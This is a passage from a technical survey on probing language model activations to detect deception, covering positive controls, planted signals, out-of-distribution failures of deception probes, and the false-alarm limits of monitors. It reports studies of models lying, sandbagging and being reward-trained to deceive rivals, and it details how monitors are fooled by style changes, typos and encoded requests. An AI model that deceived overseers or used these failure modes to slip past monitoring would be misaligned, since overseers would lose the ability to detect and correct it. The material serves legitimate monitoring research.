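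The Kimi K3 results show that similar scores from a linear probe and a neural network don't establish that honest and deceptive answers overlap in a model's activations. The linear probe scored 0.923 and the neural network 0.917, but *Telling FIBS* had chosen the training settings on another model. With the best settings for Kimi K3, the same kind of network scored 0.946 on the same activations, so the apparent ceiling of about 0.92 was partly an estimation gap. Probes that also read the other tokens and combined the layers reached 0.999.

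Different kinds of probe can also miss the same signal. Suppose three independent yes-or-no features are each present half the time, and the label is 1 when an odd number of them are present. Each feature and each product of two features then has the same average in both classes. Logistic regression on the features, or on the features and their pairwise products, will set all its weights to zero and score 0.5. Adding the product of all three makes the probe perfect. The secret trigger described earlier is an extreme case of a signal that different kinds of probe miss.

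One check that takes little compute is to average the scores of different probes. Suppose two probes each have a separation of 1, and so an AUROC of 0.760, and their scores have a correlation of 0.5 within each class. Their average has a separation of 1.15 and an AUROC of 0.793, which proves that an AUROC above 0.760 was possible. If averaging doesn't help, the probes are making the same mistakes. Overlap would cause this, but so would a signal that all the probes miss, or too little data for all of them.

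Another useful check is to change the model while keeping the texts and labels fixed. In the study by Lee and colleagues, the best layer of the instruction-tuned 8-billion-parameter Llama-3.1 gave an AUROC of 0.953 on the TruthfulQA benchmark, and the 70-billion-parameter version gave 0.979. Wrong labels would have limited both models, so the smaller model's lower score must come from its activations or from how well the probe could learn from them.

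A shared plateau is much stronger evidence of overlap if each probe has been tuned separately, its learning curve has levelled off, and its score matches a ceiling measured without probes. For behaviour the model has yet to sample, repeated runs of the same prompts can provide that ceiling. If the ceiling is an AUROC of 0.80 and three kinds of probe all level off at 0.79, overlap explains almost all of the shortfall from a perfect score. With a ceiling of 0.95, all three probes would be missing signal that is there, even though their scores agree.

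## How can researchers tell that a probe is blind to a signal that is there?

Repeated runs provide a ceiling only for behaviour the model has yet to sample, so they can't help when the label describes a response it has already written, such as whether the response contains a lie. Researchers can still run a positive control, which means testing the probe on a signal they know is present. If the probe misses that signal, its failure to detect deception is almost no evidence about the activations. If it finds the signal, the failure is stronger evidence that the activations contain no deception signal of a similar kind and strength.

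### Planting a signal of known strength

Researchers have most control over a signal's strength when they add the signal to real activations themselves. They first give the examples random labels, in the same proportions as the real ones, so that any link between activations and labels is due to chance. They then pick a direction u (a vector of length 1), add εu to every activation with a positive label, and rerun the whole pipeline, including the choice of layer, the tuning of the probe and the significance test. Repeating this with new random labels shows how often the pipeline detects a signal of strength ε. The detection floor is the smallest strength the pipeline detects reliably, say in 80% of runs. With ε = 0, the pipeline should report a signal no more often than the significance level allows.

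The value of ε means little by itself, because a shift is easier to find in a direction where the activations vary less. The separation between the two classes takes this into account:

s = ε√(uᵀΣ⁻¹u),

where Σ is the covariance matrix within each class. Suppose two uncorrelated coordinates have standard deviations of 10 and 1. A shift of 2 in the first gives s = 0.2 and a best AUROC of 0.556, while the same shift in the second gives s = 2 and a best AUROC of 0.921.

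The smallest shift that a probe reliably detects can be surprisingly large. By the formula behind the earlier learning curve, a difference-of-means probe with 300 training examples and 100 test examples of each class, in 4,096 dimensions with equal spread, detects a planted shift in 80% of runs only if the separation s is at least about 1.4. An ideal probe would have an AUROC of 0.84 at that separation. A chance-level result from this pipeline therefore supports only the claim that there is probably no shift between the class means with s much above 1.4. There might still be a signal that a better probe could detect with an AUROC of 0.80.

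Truong (2026), in *Response-Relevant Information Is Not Sufficient for Neural Training-State Equivalence*, ran a calibration like this on snapshots of small networks during training. Truong tested whether fifteen measurements of a snapshot, such as statistics of its weights, could match it with a snapshot from another training run that would react similarly to a change in training. Adding the measurements improved the matches by 16.1% over a baseline that used only the size of the weights and the training and test loss. Truong also ran placebos, which shuffled the part of the measurements that the baseline quantities do not predict, and 30% of them did at least as well as the real measurements.

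Truong checked whether the test could detect a real effect by adding a known signal to every measurement. The signal was the part of the true reaction that the baseline does not predict. When the added signal was half a standard deviation, about 20% of placebos still did at least as well as the altered data. At one standard deviation, fewer than 2% did. On a common scale, this puts the detection threshold at 0.710 and the real measurements' own linear signal at 0.092. The paper concludes that insensitivity is unlikely to explain the negative result. That is true for signals at or above the threshold, but the signal in the real measurements was about an eighth as strong, and the test would probably have missed it. The paper makes no claim about signals that weak.

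### Simulated activations can flatter the test

In *Excess Separability*, Braun (2026) planted signals in artificial activations to calibrate a test for benchmark contamination, where a model has seen a benchmark's questions during training. The test uses a linear probe at every layer to distinguish the suspect questions from reference questions that the model is believed not to have seen, and measures how the probes' accuracy changes with depth. Differences in wording are already detectable at the embedding layer, before the model has done any processing, so a rise in accuracy at later layers could indicate memorisation.

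With 200 suspect questions and 400 reference questions, the test detected an effect of size 1.5 in 86% of runs on a simple simulation and 78% of runs on one with correlated layers and other features of real transformers. Each figure comes from only 40 to 60 runs, so it could be off by about ten percentage points. The test detected effects of size 3 every time and was unreliable below about 1. These sizes are in the simulations' own units. In terms of accuracy, a power of 0.8 requires a rise of roughly one to two percentage points between the embedding layer and the best layer. Braun says that a null result must therefore come with a detection floor.

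The test also has to estimate how much of the accuracy comes from wording alone, so it splits the reference questions by a surface feature of the text and trains probes to distinguish the two halves. When Braun switched from a feature that closely tracked the real difference in wording to one only loosely related to it, the test's power fell from 0.825 to 0.450. The false-positive rate stayed at or below 5%, so checking only for false positives would not have revealed the loss of power.

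A problem appeared in real models that had not shown up in the simulations. The estimated effect of wording depended heavily on how the reference questions were split, and its standard deviation was 1.30 to 1.56 times that of the test statistic under shuffled labels. Accounting for this raised the one significant p-value from 0.0075 to 0.0745. As a positive control, Braun also ran the test on models that other researchers had deliberately trained on benchmark questions. The test did not detect the contamination at either level of repetition, so its null results on other models can't rule out contamination this light. Braun proposes training models on questions repeated between 1 and 32 times and reporting the smallest number of repetitions the test can detect.

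### A task the probe should be able to do

Researchers can also test the probe on a label that the activations almost certainly carry. *Before the Choice* (Sion, 2026) did this after a failed attempt to find out whether the language model Gemma-4-31B-it represents the path it decides against. In that attempt, the model read the rules of a small graph and chose between two opening moves, A and B, to reach the larger reward. Sion applied a probe to the model's activation just before it answered, to try to identify, from six names, the state two steps along the rejected branch.

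A prediction counted only if the probe was right in both of two related graphs, which random guessing achieves about 2.8% of the time. Sion preregistered the probe and the criterion and ran the test once, on 293 pairs. The probe got 2.0% right. A baseline that used seven features of the text and the model's choice, but no activations, got 19.5%, so the test failed. The activations might not have made the rejected branch accessible, or the probe might have been unable to read it.

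Sion left the original conclusion in place and tested the probe on easier tasks. The probe could not reliably identify even states that the prompt named explicitly, although ordinary linear probes predicted the model's choice from the activations with 97–100% accuracy. It failed because it represented the six names as fixed embeddings taken out of context. When it instead used activations from the places where the names appear in the prompt, it identified the state after the chosen move about 96% of the time.

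That repair revealed a flaw in the task. Only two states lay two steps along, one on each branch, so a probe that could detect the one on the chosen branch could identify the other by elimination. A control that did this got 81.8% of the pairs right, while the repaired probe got 68.8%. Sion therefore built new pairs of graphs, in which two states on the rejected branch swap roles while the model's choice and the activations for both names stay the same. Elimination doesn't help with these pairs, and guessing gives an accuracy of 50%.

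This time the probe had to pass a positive control, which was to identify the state after the chosen move among twelve candidates with an accuracy of at least 0.80. It reached only 0.399, so Sion classed its score of 0.479 on the rejected branch as inconclusive. One problem was the layer, which had been chosen from scores on the rejected branch that were themselves close to chance. The other was a shortage of data. At a better layer, accuracy on the control rose with the number of training graphs:

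| Training graphs, approximately | Accuracy on the control |
|---|---|
| 218 | 0.394 |
| 421 | 0.621 |
| 852 | 0.752 |

With still more graphs, the probe reached 0.886. On a second control, which involved predicting how the chosen branch continues, it scored 0.756. Its accuracy on the rejected branch was still no better than chance, at 0.521 (95% interval 0.480 to 0.557).

This second null result is much stronger evidence than the first, because the probe would very likely have found the rejected branch if it were as readable as the chosen one. But each control had a fixed strength, so the controls do not show how weak a signal the probe could detect. Sion estimated that a confirmatory test with about 600 groups of graphs would have a power of only 0.35 if the true advantage over guessing were 0.02, and decided not to run it. The null result also depends on the order of the prompt. When the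 rules that differed came before the candidate names, the same kind of probe scored 0.703 on the rejected branch.

### Control tasks and the two parts of the loss

Computational linguists had earlier worried about the opposite problem, that a high score might reflect the probe's own learning more than the information in the activations. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed comparing the real task with one that has random labels. They assigned each word in the vocabulary one of 45 part-of-speech tags at random and kept that tag wherever the word occurred. A probe can learn these tags only by memorising them word by word. The table shows accuracy on activations from ELMo, an early language model. Selectivity is accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on the random-label task.

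| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

Hewitt and Liang prefer selective probes because a high score from one is more likely to reflect how the activations are organised. This preference can mislead researchers trying to explain a low score, because the restriction that makes a probe selective may also be why it fails on the real task. The activations identify the word and the word determines its random tag, so the control task also serves as a positive control for reading arbitrary facts about words. The 1,000-unit network is the least selective of the three and the most sensitive.

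*Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions the assumption that accuracy on random tags measures only the probe's ability to memorise. Its method prompts a language model instead of training a separate classifier, yet it reached 74.48% on random tags, 19.80 points below its score on real tags.

Pimentel and colleagues reject the choice between activations that encode a property and a probe that learns the task, calling it "a false dichotomy". In their view a probe estimates mutual information, and its loss gives a lower bound:

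I(T;R) ≥ H(T) − L,

where L is the probe's cross-entropy, T the label and R the activation. The better the probe, the tighter the bound, so they recommend the best-performing probe available, however complex. When even the best probe is weak, the bound is close to zero and places almost no limit on what the activations contain.

Zhu and Rudzicz support the distinction by splitting the loss into three terms, L = H(T) − I(T;R) + KL(p‖q). L and H(T) determine only the difference between the information in the activations, I(T;R), and the misfit of the probe, KL(p‖q). With two equally common classes, H(T) is 1 bit. If the loss is 0.9 bits, the activations may contain 0.1 bits that the probe uses perfectly, the full bit with a misfit of 0.9 bits, or any amount in between. A linear probe has a loss of 1 bit both on the XOR layout, where information and misfit are each 1 bit, and on two identical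 clouds, where both are zero. Calculating the misfit directly would require the true posterior probabilities p, which the probe is trained to estimate.

A second measurement can separate the two terms of the loss, H(T) − I(T;R) and the probe's misfit. When the model has not yet sampled the behaviour, repeated runs estimate the first term, and the rest of the loss is misfit. A positive control uses a different label, for which the information in the activations is already known. With Hewitt and Liang's fixed random tags, the activations determine the label, so the loss on the control task is all misfit, including unavoidable errors on words absent from the training data. Zhu and Rudzicz instead treat the random labels as independent of the activations, which would be correct if every occurrence of a word drew a new label. Under either assumption, using the control to correct the real task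 works only if the probe fits both tasks about equally well.

Pimentel and colleagues instead keep the real labels and compare the activations with a degraded version, such as the word identities described earlier. The drop in performance estimates how much information the degraded version lacks. The true value can't be negative, but the estimate can be, because the two probes may have different misfits. Zhu and Rudzicz show that both kinds of control have almost the same error, which is a difference between two misfits that nobody can compute. They report that the two approaches "highly agree" on which probes are good, but the rank correlations over more than 10,000 probe settings were only 0.16 for English, 0.09 for French and 0.14 for Spanish, so the choice of control would often change which probe looks best.

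Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, measure how many bits it takes to transmit the labels to someone who has the activations, including the bits needed because the probe must be learned. Truong cites a layer where accuracy was 97.5% on real tags and 91.9% on random ones, while the code lengths were 85 and 470 kilobits respectively. The gap in code length reflects the extra effort of predicting the random tags, which accuracy doesn't measure. Code length alone can't explain why a probe is weak, because the code gets longer both when information is missing and when it is hard to extract.

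### Tests that find too much

A sensitive test is useful only if it detects nothing when there is no signal. Braun requires researchers to run the full pipeline with random labels. Any apparent signal in that run indicates a leak, usually in how the researcher standardised or split the data. But a test can pass this check and still respond to the wrong signal.

Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Unread or Unenforced?*, tested whether two guard models, which screen requests for harmful content, still represented that content when it was disguised. They disguised 100 harmful and 100 harmless requests with 19 encodings, including ciphers and invisible characters. They trained a linear probe on the guards' activations for the plain requests and tested it on their activations for the encoded ones. An ordinary permutation test compares the probe's score with scores under shuffled labels. The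 table shows how many encodings passed that test and how many remained as the researchers made the checks stricter.

| Check | Llama Guard 3 | WildGuard |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary permutation test | 17 | 12 |
| Shuffling only among requests of similar length | 6 | 7 |
| Also clearly above the scores on undecodable encodings | 4 | 4 |
| Also different requests for training and testing | 3 | 4 |

The language model underlying the first guard could decode only seven of the encodings, and the one underlying the second only five. If the guards themselves could decode no more, at least ten of the original acceptances for the first and seven for the second were false. Harmful and harmless requests differed in length, and the encodings preserved the difference. Shuffling all the labels breaks their link to length as well as to content, so a probe that had learned only length could still pass this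 check. The probe also relied partly on having seen the same requests in training. On the encoding with the highest score, AUROC fell from 0.985 to 0.845 when Zhang and colleagues trained and tested on different requests.

Sion found another source of false alarms before collecting data for the redesigned test. The original plan was to count a pair of graphs as a success if the probe was right in both, on the assumption that guessing would achieve this 25% of the time. However, a probe that detects no signal but always gives opposite answers in the two graphs gets both right half the time. In simulations, such probes passed the planned test every time, so Sion switched to accuracy on single graphs and a test that allows for dependence within pairs.

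Stricter checks can also discard weak signals that are real. For one encoding, Llama Guard's AUROC was 0.706, just below the cutoff of 0.707, and it ranged from 0.63 to 0.79 depending on the split. Zhang and colleagues call such cases "unmeasured" rather than "not decoded". They do the same for the ciphers, where a linear probe may be the wrong tool. Planting signals of known strength and running them through all four checks would show how strong a real signal must be to pass.

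### Signals unlike the planted one

Planting a shift in the activations calibrates a probe only for detecting shifts. To plant an XOR signal instead, a researcher can give each activation two random signs, a and b, each +1 or −1, and label it positive if they are equal. The researcher then adds ε(au + bv) to the activation, where u and v are perpendicular directions. If the original activations are independent normal noise with a standard deviation of 1, both classes are symmetric around the same mean, so every linear probe has an AUROC of 0.5 however large ε is. With ε = 3, a classifier that multiplies the coordinates along u and v is wrong only 0.3% of the time. A linear pipeline could therefore detect very small shifts reliably but miss this much clearer signal. Truong also states that the calibration does not cover nonlinear structure.

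Researchers can plant several kinds of signal and report a detection floor for each. Besides a shift and an XOR pattern, they might plant a signal at only one token of a response, or in only a fraction of the examples, as Hai and Li did by putting demographic markers in some sentences. No set of planted signals can cover every way a network might store information.

If researchers use a label that the model itself encodes as the control, they don't have to guess the form of the signal, but the label may be easier to read than the target. For a deception probe, they could use lies that the model is instructed to tell. The activations would then also encode the instruction, so the probe could pass the control by detecting the instruction and still miss unprompted lies. Researchers could remove that shortcut by giving the same instruction in the honest examples and keeping only those where the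 model ignored it.

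## Does failure on new data mean that the classes overlap?

Probes are often used on requests and responses unlike their training data, and their scores often drop. The drop by itself is not evidence of overlap, because the best achievable score on the new data depends only on how the two classes are distributed there, while the probe's direction was fitted to the old data.

### A direction that stops working

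Suppose the first coordinate of an activation responds to a cue, such as an instruction to play a character, and the second responds to deception. Within each class, the two coordinates vary independently with a standard deviation of 1. In the training data, the cue goes with deception, so the class means differ by 3 in the first coordinate and by 2 in the second. The best linear probe weights the coordinates in the ratio 3 to 2, because the training data contains no evidence that the first is less reliable. This probe separates the class means by √(3² + 2²) = 3.61 standard deviations.

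| Role of the cue in the new data | AUROC of the old probe | Best AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Still goes with deception | 0.995 | 0.995 |
| Unrelated to the label | 0.784 | 0.921 |
| Goes with honesty | 0.163 | 0.995 |

In the last row, the separation along the old direction is (2² − 3²)/3.61 = −1.39, so the probe usually ranks honest responses above deceptive ones, even though the two classes are exactly as far apart as they were in training.

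On new data, the probe's error therefore includes the approximation and estimation gaps plus extra error from using a direction chosen for other data. This extra error can be large even when the Bayes error is zero.

### Fitting a fresh probe

A researcher can test whether the classes overlap in the new data by labelling some of it, fitting a fresh probe on one part and scoring it on the rest. Moustafa and colleagues call this an "upper-bound probe" and treat its score as a ceiling. But like any probe's score, it is a lower bound on the best achievable score, apart from sampling error. The name is more accurate if it means a rough limit for probes trained on other data, though one with far more training data could beat the fresh probe.

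A high score from the fresh probe therefore rules out heavy overlap. A low score could mean either that the classes overlap or that the probe is weak. Too little training data is a likely cause, because labelled examples from the new setting are often scarce. The researcher also has to keep all variants of a prompt together in either the training set or the test set, or the fresh probe may look better than it is.

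Moustafa and colleagues trained six kinds of probe on data that included 1,000 examples from DolusChat, a collection of fabrications, omissions and exaggerations. They tested the probes on four types of lie from the Liars' Bench benchmark. The table shows AUROCs for the model Mistral-Small-3.1-24B at one fifth and two thirds of its depth.

| Type of lie | Logistic regression on the response | Probe after a follow-up question | Fresh probe after the same question |
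|---|---|---|---|
| Convincing the user of a false claim about itself | 0.76, 0.84 | 0.54, 0.55 | 1.00, 1.00 |
| Hiding knowledge of the user's gender | 0.40, 0.56 | 0.43, 0.29 | 1.00, 1.00 |
| Choosing a wrong answer in a harmful context | 0.64, 0.31 | 0.47, 0.44 | 0.75, 0.82 |
| Denying hazardous knowledge | 0.14, 0.13 | 0.42, 0.12 | 0.94, 0.95 |

The last two columns use the same activations, so the difference between them comes from the training data. The logistic regression in the first column uses activations averaged over the response, which could account for some of its shortfall.

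Changing the form of the probe didn't help with denials of hazardous knowledge. Two thirds of the way through the model, all six kinds of probe, including one that used products of entries, scored between 0.12 and 0.19. Changing the lies used for training mattered more, but with no consistent pattern. Omissions were the best training data for detecting these denials at both depths, while fabrications or exaggerations were better for detecting attempts to convince the user of a false claim. The mixture of all three was not the best on any of the four tests, so more varied training data doesn't guarantee a better probe.

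On Gemma-2-27B, the fresh probe scored 0.92, 0.77, 0.61 and 0.79 on the four types of lie. The low score of 0.61, for wrong answers in a harmful context, could mean that the classes overlap, that the probe had too few examples or that the signal is in a form that a linear probe can't use. The score alone doesn't show which.

*One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (Natarajan, Jain and colleagues, 2026), a study of Gemma 2 9B, provides clearer evidence. Its standard probe was trained on true statements, each preceded by an instruction to pretend to be either an honest or a deceptive person. That probe averaged 0.689 over ten deception data sets and scored only 0.374 on lies about known facts from MASK, the honesty benchmark described earlier. Fresh probes, each trained on 80% of one data set and tested on the rest, scored at least 0.993 on nine of the ten, so overlap can explain almost none of the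 standard probe's shortfall on those nine.

Natarajan and colleagues also trained 2,000 probes with different instructions, facts, layers and token positions. The choice of instructions accounted for 70.6% of the variation in score, and the layer for 2.7%. Instructions about lying under pressure raised the AUROC on the MASK lies from 0.374 to 0.697. But the researchers picked the best instructions for each data set after seeing the results, so a developer who doesn't know which kind of deception to expect would do worse.

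### Deception probes away from home

Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues at Apollo Research reported AUROCs of 0.96 to 0.999 for Llama-3.3-70B on their own test sets. A 2026 replication ran their published responses through five open models with 1 to 9 billion parameters and trained a new probe on each of three data sets. The probes' AUROCs averaged between 0.88 and 0.91 on held-out examples from the data set they were trained on, but 0.468 across 30 tests on a different data set.

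That average combines very different results. Probes trained on roleplay and tested on sandbagging (deliberately doing badly on a test) scored between 0.157 and 0.273 on the five models, while the other 25 tests averaged about 0.52. The roleplay data are free-form dialogues and the sandbagging data are multiple-choice answers, so features of the format may have correlated with the label in opposite directions in the two datasets. The results don't contradict the original study, because the small models were only processing text that the 70-billion-parameter model had written.

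A change of writing style can be enough to make a probe fail. *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs* trained probes on four sizes of Gemma 3 to tell honest from deliberately false answers to factual questions. The probes scored at least 0.998 on held-out questions. The paper then added a style instruction, such as to answer like a pirate or a robot, to both the honest and the deceptive prompts. Averaged over eight styles, the AUROC was 0.652 for the model with 1 billion parameters, 0.759 at 4 billion, 0.609 at 12 billion and 0.485 at 27 billion.

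Adding four of the styles to the training data gave an AUROC on the other four of 0.979 at 4 billion parameters and 0.983 at 27 billion. The paper concludes that the collapse in the largest model came entirely from narrow training data. But the retrained probe for that model also read layer 34 instead of layer 27. Without the extra styles, a probe scored 0.485 on the four unseen styles at layer 27 and 0.921 at layer 34. The varied training data added another 0.062, so most of the recovery came with the change of layer. Both scores at layer 34 still show that honest and deceptive answers were easy to separate in the new styles.

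A change in the kind of deception caused larger failures. In the 27-billion-parameter model, the probe for false factual answers scored 0.147 on answers that contradict the model's own beliefs, while a probe trained on such answers scored 1.00. The paper attributes this to different kinds of deception occupying different regions of the activation space, and rules out a poor choice of layer as the cause. The argument about layers needs checking, because the average score used for that comparison is 0.602, but the paper's individual scores for the same six pairings average 0.418. Accidental cues that differ between the data sets would produce the same pattern as different kinds of deception.

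EleutherAI, a group that researches open language models, had similar trouble in a 2026 contest to build lie detectors. It trained more than ten linear probes, which often did well on the development data but scored at or below chance on the contest's hidden data. After the contest, it tested the five probes it still had on 28 data sets covering lies, secret-keeping, sandbagging and concealment by agents. Each probe did very well on some data sets and was significantly inverted on at least one. The group thinks the probes find real signals of lying in particular settings, but that the meaning of those signals changes with the context.

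### Why a score of 0.15 is good news about the activations

A score well below 0.5 shows that the activations carry information about the labels, provided there are enough examples to rule out chance. In the replication, the sandbagging set had 512 honest and 420 deceptive examples, so chance scores would have a standard deviation of 0.019. Even the inverted score closest to 0.5, which was 0.273, is about 12 standard deviations below it.

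An inverted score also limits how much the classes can overlap. Reversing the sign of a probe with an AUROC of 0.147 gives 0.853, so by the earlier bound the total variation distance is at least 1 − √(2 × 0.147) = 0.46. If the classes are equally common, the Bayes error is at most 0.27. A probe with an AUROC of 0.60 only guarantees a distance of at least 0.11, even though its original score is higher.

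Reversing the sign of a probe's scores shows how well it separates the classes in the new data, but doesn't make it a reliable monitor. Someone has to label examples from the new setting to know that the sign needs reversing, and the reversed probe will usually fail on the original training data. Researchers also shouldn't average AUROCs over data sets to find out whether a signal is present. A probe that scores 0.1 on one set and 0.9 on another averages 0.5, although both sets contain a strong signal.

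### When two properties coincide in training

Inversion is easiest to understand when the experimenter controls both the property the probe is meant to detect and the one it may detect instead. In *The Truth Was Never Gone*, Jayabahu (2026) built a game in which the prompt states a secret bit, for example, that an access flag is set to 1. The person asking for the bit is introduced as an ally or a rival. The model should tell an ally the truth and a rival the opposite. It answers with a single letter, and the code that links letters to bits changes on every trial.

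With an ally, the answer the game prescribes is always the true bit, so a probe trained only on ally trials gets the same labels whether the researcher wants it to detect the truth or the prescribed answer. Jayabahu calls this "perfect aliasing". With a rival, the prescribed answer is always the opposite of the true bit. Swapping the two classes turns an AUROC of a into 1 − a, so the probe's AUROCs for the true bit and the prescribed answer add up to 1 on rival trials. A probe with an AUROC near 0 for the true bit therefore has an AUROC near 1 for the prescribed answer.

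Jayabahu trained Gemma-2-9B with rewards until it lied to rivals on every trial. At the final layer, a probe trained on ally trials had an average AUROC of 0.006 for the true bit on rival trials, over three training runs. A probe trained on both kinds of trial scored 1.000 on the same held-out activations, so the first probe's failure doesn't show that the model had learned to hide the truth or had stopped representing it. The second probe had about 700 training examples instead of 350, so the experiment doesn't show how much of the gain came from separating the two properties.

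Because the prompt states the bit, injectivity already implies a Bayes error of zero. The experiment also shows that a linear probe is enough to recover the bit. No linear probe could compute the true bit from the prescribed answer and the speaker's role alone, because it is their XOR. The activations must therefore contain something more, perhaps just a copy of the bit from the prompt.

To test for simple copying, Jayabahu used prompts that made the model work out the bit by comparing two quantities. In Gemma-2-9B, a probe trained on both kinds of trial stayed at chance up to layer 16 and reached 1.000 in later layers, whereas a bit stated in the prompt was readable by layer 4. The model in this version followed instructions to deceive, and it lied less consistently. Training with rewards on the harder task never produced a model that lied to rivals and told allies the truth.

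Aliasing can invert a score, but it doesn't always. Two other models, versions of Llama and Mistral, learned to give rivals the same answer whatever the bit was. Probes trained on their ally trials scored 0.815 and 0.969 for the true bit on rival trials.

Refitting a probe can also mislead if the two properties are still correlated in the new training data. Jayabahu gave Llama-3.1-8B 14 variants of the system prompt and trained a new probe on the ally trials of each one. The AUROCs on rival trials ranged from 0.080 to 1.000, as if some prompts had inverted the representation. A fixed probe, trained on another prompt, scored between 0.875 and 1.000 on the same variants. For one variant, both probes classified held-out ally trials perfectly, but on rival trials the new probe scored 0.080 and the fixed probe scored 0.986. A new probe therefore tests for overlap only if its training data include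 labelled examples from the setting where the old probe failed.

Researchers can find out which property a probe follows by testing it on cases where the possible properties conflict. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2026) does this with eight linear probes from earlier work. In one test, the model has to add 7 and 6 and put the answer in square brackets. The true answer appears as "(13)", which breaks the formatting rule, and the false one as "[11]", which follows it. A probe that detects obedience to instructions will rate the false answer as more truthful. In two further tests, truth conflicts with the likelihood of the response and with the private beliefs of a character the model is playing, respectively.

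All eight probes failed at least one of the three tests. Von Klinski and colleagues then trained a new linear probe on simple facts, including answers that conflict with an instruction, and it passed all three. A linear probe could therefore separate the true and false answers in these tests, even where the earlier probes failed.

### Typos and where the probe reads

Small changes to a text can move an activation without changing what the text means. In *Latent Undertow*, David, Fomin and LeVi (2026) studied this with a linear probe that reads the last token of the user's message to detect malicious prompts in Llama-3.1-8B. At a 1% false positive rate, the probe caught 97.4% of malicious prompts. It caught 85.4% when the messages contained ordinary slips, such as a mistyped letter or a full stop in place of a question mark. Each message had an average of 3.3 slips, mostly near the end. The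 AUROC fell only from 0.998 to 0.993.

A typo rotated the activation at its own token by 43 to 56 degrees, depending on the model and layer, but less than 15% of that effect remained about ten tokens later. David and colleagues therefore appended a fixed text of about 30 tokens to the message, retrained the probe to read the end of it, and discarded the added text before the model wrote its reply. The new probe caught 99.3% of malicious prompts without typos and 98.7% with them. A probe retrained at the original position on messages with typos caught only 93.8%. Typos hurt a small neural network at the original position as much as they hurt the linear probe.

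The appended text is the same for every message, so it can't add information about whether a message is malicious. The typos had made the classes overlap at the probe's resolution, and the model's processing of the next few tokens removed most of that overlap.

Reading later helped much less with unfamiliar kinds of prompt than with typos. When David and colleagues left a whole data set out of training and tested on it without typos, the linear probe's average accuracy was 77.5%, or 81.5% with the appended text. On the seven held-out sets that contained both classes, detection at 1% false positives rose only from 38.9% to 47.2%. A probe that typos barely affect can therefore still rely on patterns that hold only in its training data.

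### What a fresh probe leaves open

In nearly all of these cases, some probe separated the new classes well. The original probes failed because they had learned a direction that correlated with the label in one data set, or because they read activations at a position that small changes in the text could disturb. These failures are evidence about training data and probe design. A researcher who interpreted them as evidence of overlap would have abandoned activations that contained a usable signal.

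However, a probe can separate the labels without detecting deception, and fresh probes can learn new shortcuts as easily as the old ones did. In the test of denied hazardous knowledge, a response counts as deceptive when the model denies knowing something it knows, so a probe might score 0.95 largely by recognising denials. The pressure test of Gemma 3 gives direct evidence of such a shortcut. Between 29% and 41% of its "deceptive" answers contained the correct answer, because the model had failed to lie as instructed. The probes scored these as highly as real lies, with AUROCs of at least 0.998 for both in the two models where the paper compared them. The probes may have detected an intention to deceive, or only the instruction to do so.

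Most benchmarks share this weakness because they ask the model to deceive. von Klinski and colleagues avoided one version of the problem in their data on models playing characters such as a flat-earther. The original true and false answers had different system prompts, so a newly trained probe could have scored perfectly by detecting which prompt was used. They placed both answers after the flat-earther's prompt, and many of the earlier probes then failed. The drawback is that the model would not naturally have given one of the two answers after that prompt.

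Training a fresh probe for each setting also can't show that a single probe would work in all of them. Suppose deception moves activations in one direction during roleplay and in the opposite direction during a multiple-choice test, and changes nothing else. A fresh linear probe would succeed in each setting, but a linear probe trained on both together would be near chance. A nonlinear probe that could also detect the setting would succeed in both. To tell whether one linear probe is enough, researchers would have to train it on all the settings together and score it on each setting separately. Jayabahu trained on ally and rival trials together but did not keep the held-out scores for allies, so it is still partly unclear whether one linear probe is enough even in that simple game.

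There is little data for fitting a fresh probe to deception that arises without instructions. The Gemma 3 study tried to collect examples of sandbagging by instructing its models to fail questions they could answer, but got at most one usable example per model. Jayabahu's reward-trained models come closer to unprompted deception, but in a game with one-letter answers. EleutherAI considers long agentic tasks harder still, because a model can mislead through omissions and slanted reports without making a clearly false claim. Until people can label such behaviour reliably, nobody can run the test that would distinguish a badly trained probe from real overlap.

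## Does a high ceiling make a detector usable?

A detector may be of no use to an operator even if a fresh probe or repeated runs show that the best achievable AUROC is high. AUROC averages performance over all thresholds, but a monitor runs at only one. That threshold has to let nearly all honest responses through, because every alarm interrupts a user or takes up a reviewer's time.

### The low end of the curve

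The two normal clouds with separation s = 2 have a best AUROC of 0.921. The best detector for them flags a response when its score is more than z standard deviations above the honest average, where z depends on the false-positive rate the operator tolerates. Its detection rate is Φ(s − z). At a 1% false-positive rate, z is 2.33, so the detection rate is Φ(−0.33) = 0.37.

| False-positive rate | Best detection rate, s = 2 (AUROC 0.921) | Best detection rate, s = 3 (AUROC 0.983) |
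|---|---|---|
| 10% | 76% | 96% |
| 5% | 64% | 91% |
| 1% | 37% | 75% |
| 0.1% | 14% | 46% |

The Bayes error is no better a guide to whether a detector is usable. For s = 2 and equally common classes it is 0.159, but the threshold that achieves it flags 16% of honest responses, which few operators would accept.

Repeated runs can reveal the same problem without any assumption about normal clouds. For the four equally common prompts from the earlier example, with probabilities 0, 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9, the best possible AUROC is 0.913. A detector that flags only the prompt with p = 0.9 catches 60% of the runs with the behaviour and flags 4% of the others. To get down to 1% false positives, it has to flag a random quarter of that prompt's runs, which catches 15% of the runs with the behaviour. This limit applies to every detector that reads the end of the prompt, even one that outputs each p exactly.

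The blog post *PSA* asks researchers who build misalignment classifiers to report detection rates at false-positive rates of 0.001, 0.01 and 0.05.

### When most alarms are false

Suppose one response in 1,000 is deceptive and the detector for s = 2 is set to a 1% false-positive rate. Among 100,000 responses, it catches 37 of the 100 deceptive ones and flags 999 of the 99,900 honest ones, so about 96% of its alarms are false. If a detector caught all 100 at the same false-positive rate, 91% of its alarms would still be false, so raising the detection rate alone hardly helps the people who review the alarms. *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 1999) makes this argument about computer security and concludes that the false-alarm rate is the limiting factor for an intrusion detector.

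The share of alarms that are real is called precision. *PreAct-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for monitors of language models, calculates it for any base rate π:

precision = πD / (πD + (1 − π)F),

where D is the detection rate and F the false-positive rate. If π is 0.001, half of the alarms are real only when D is 999 times F. Raising the threshold of the s = 2 detector does eventually reach that ratio, but by then it catches about 1.5% of deceptive responses.

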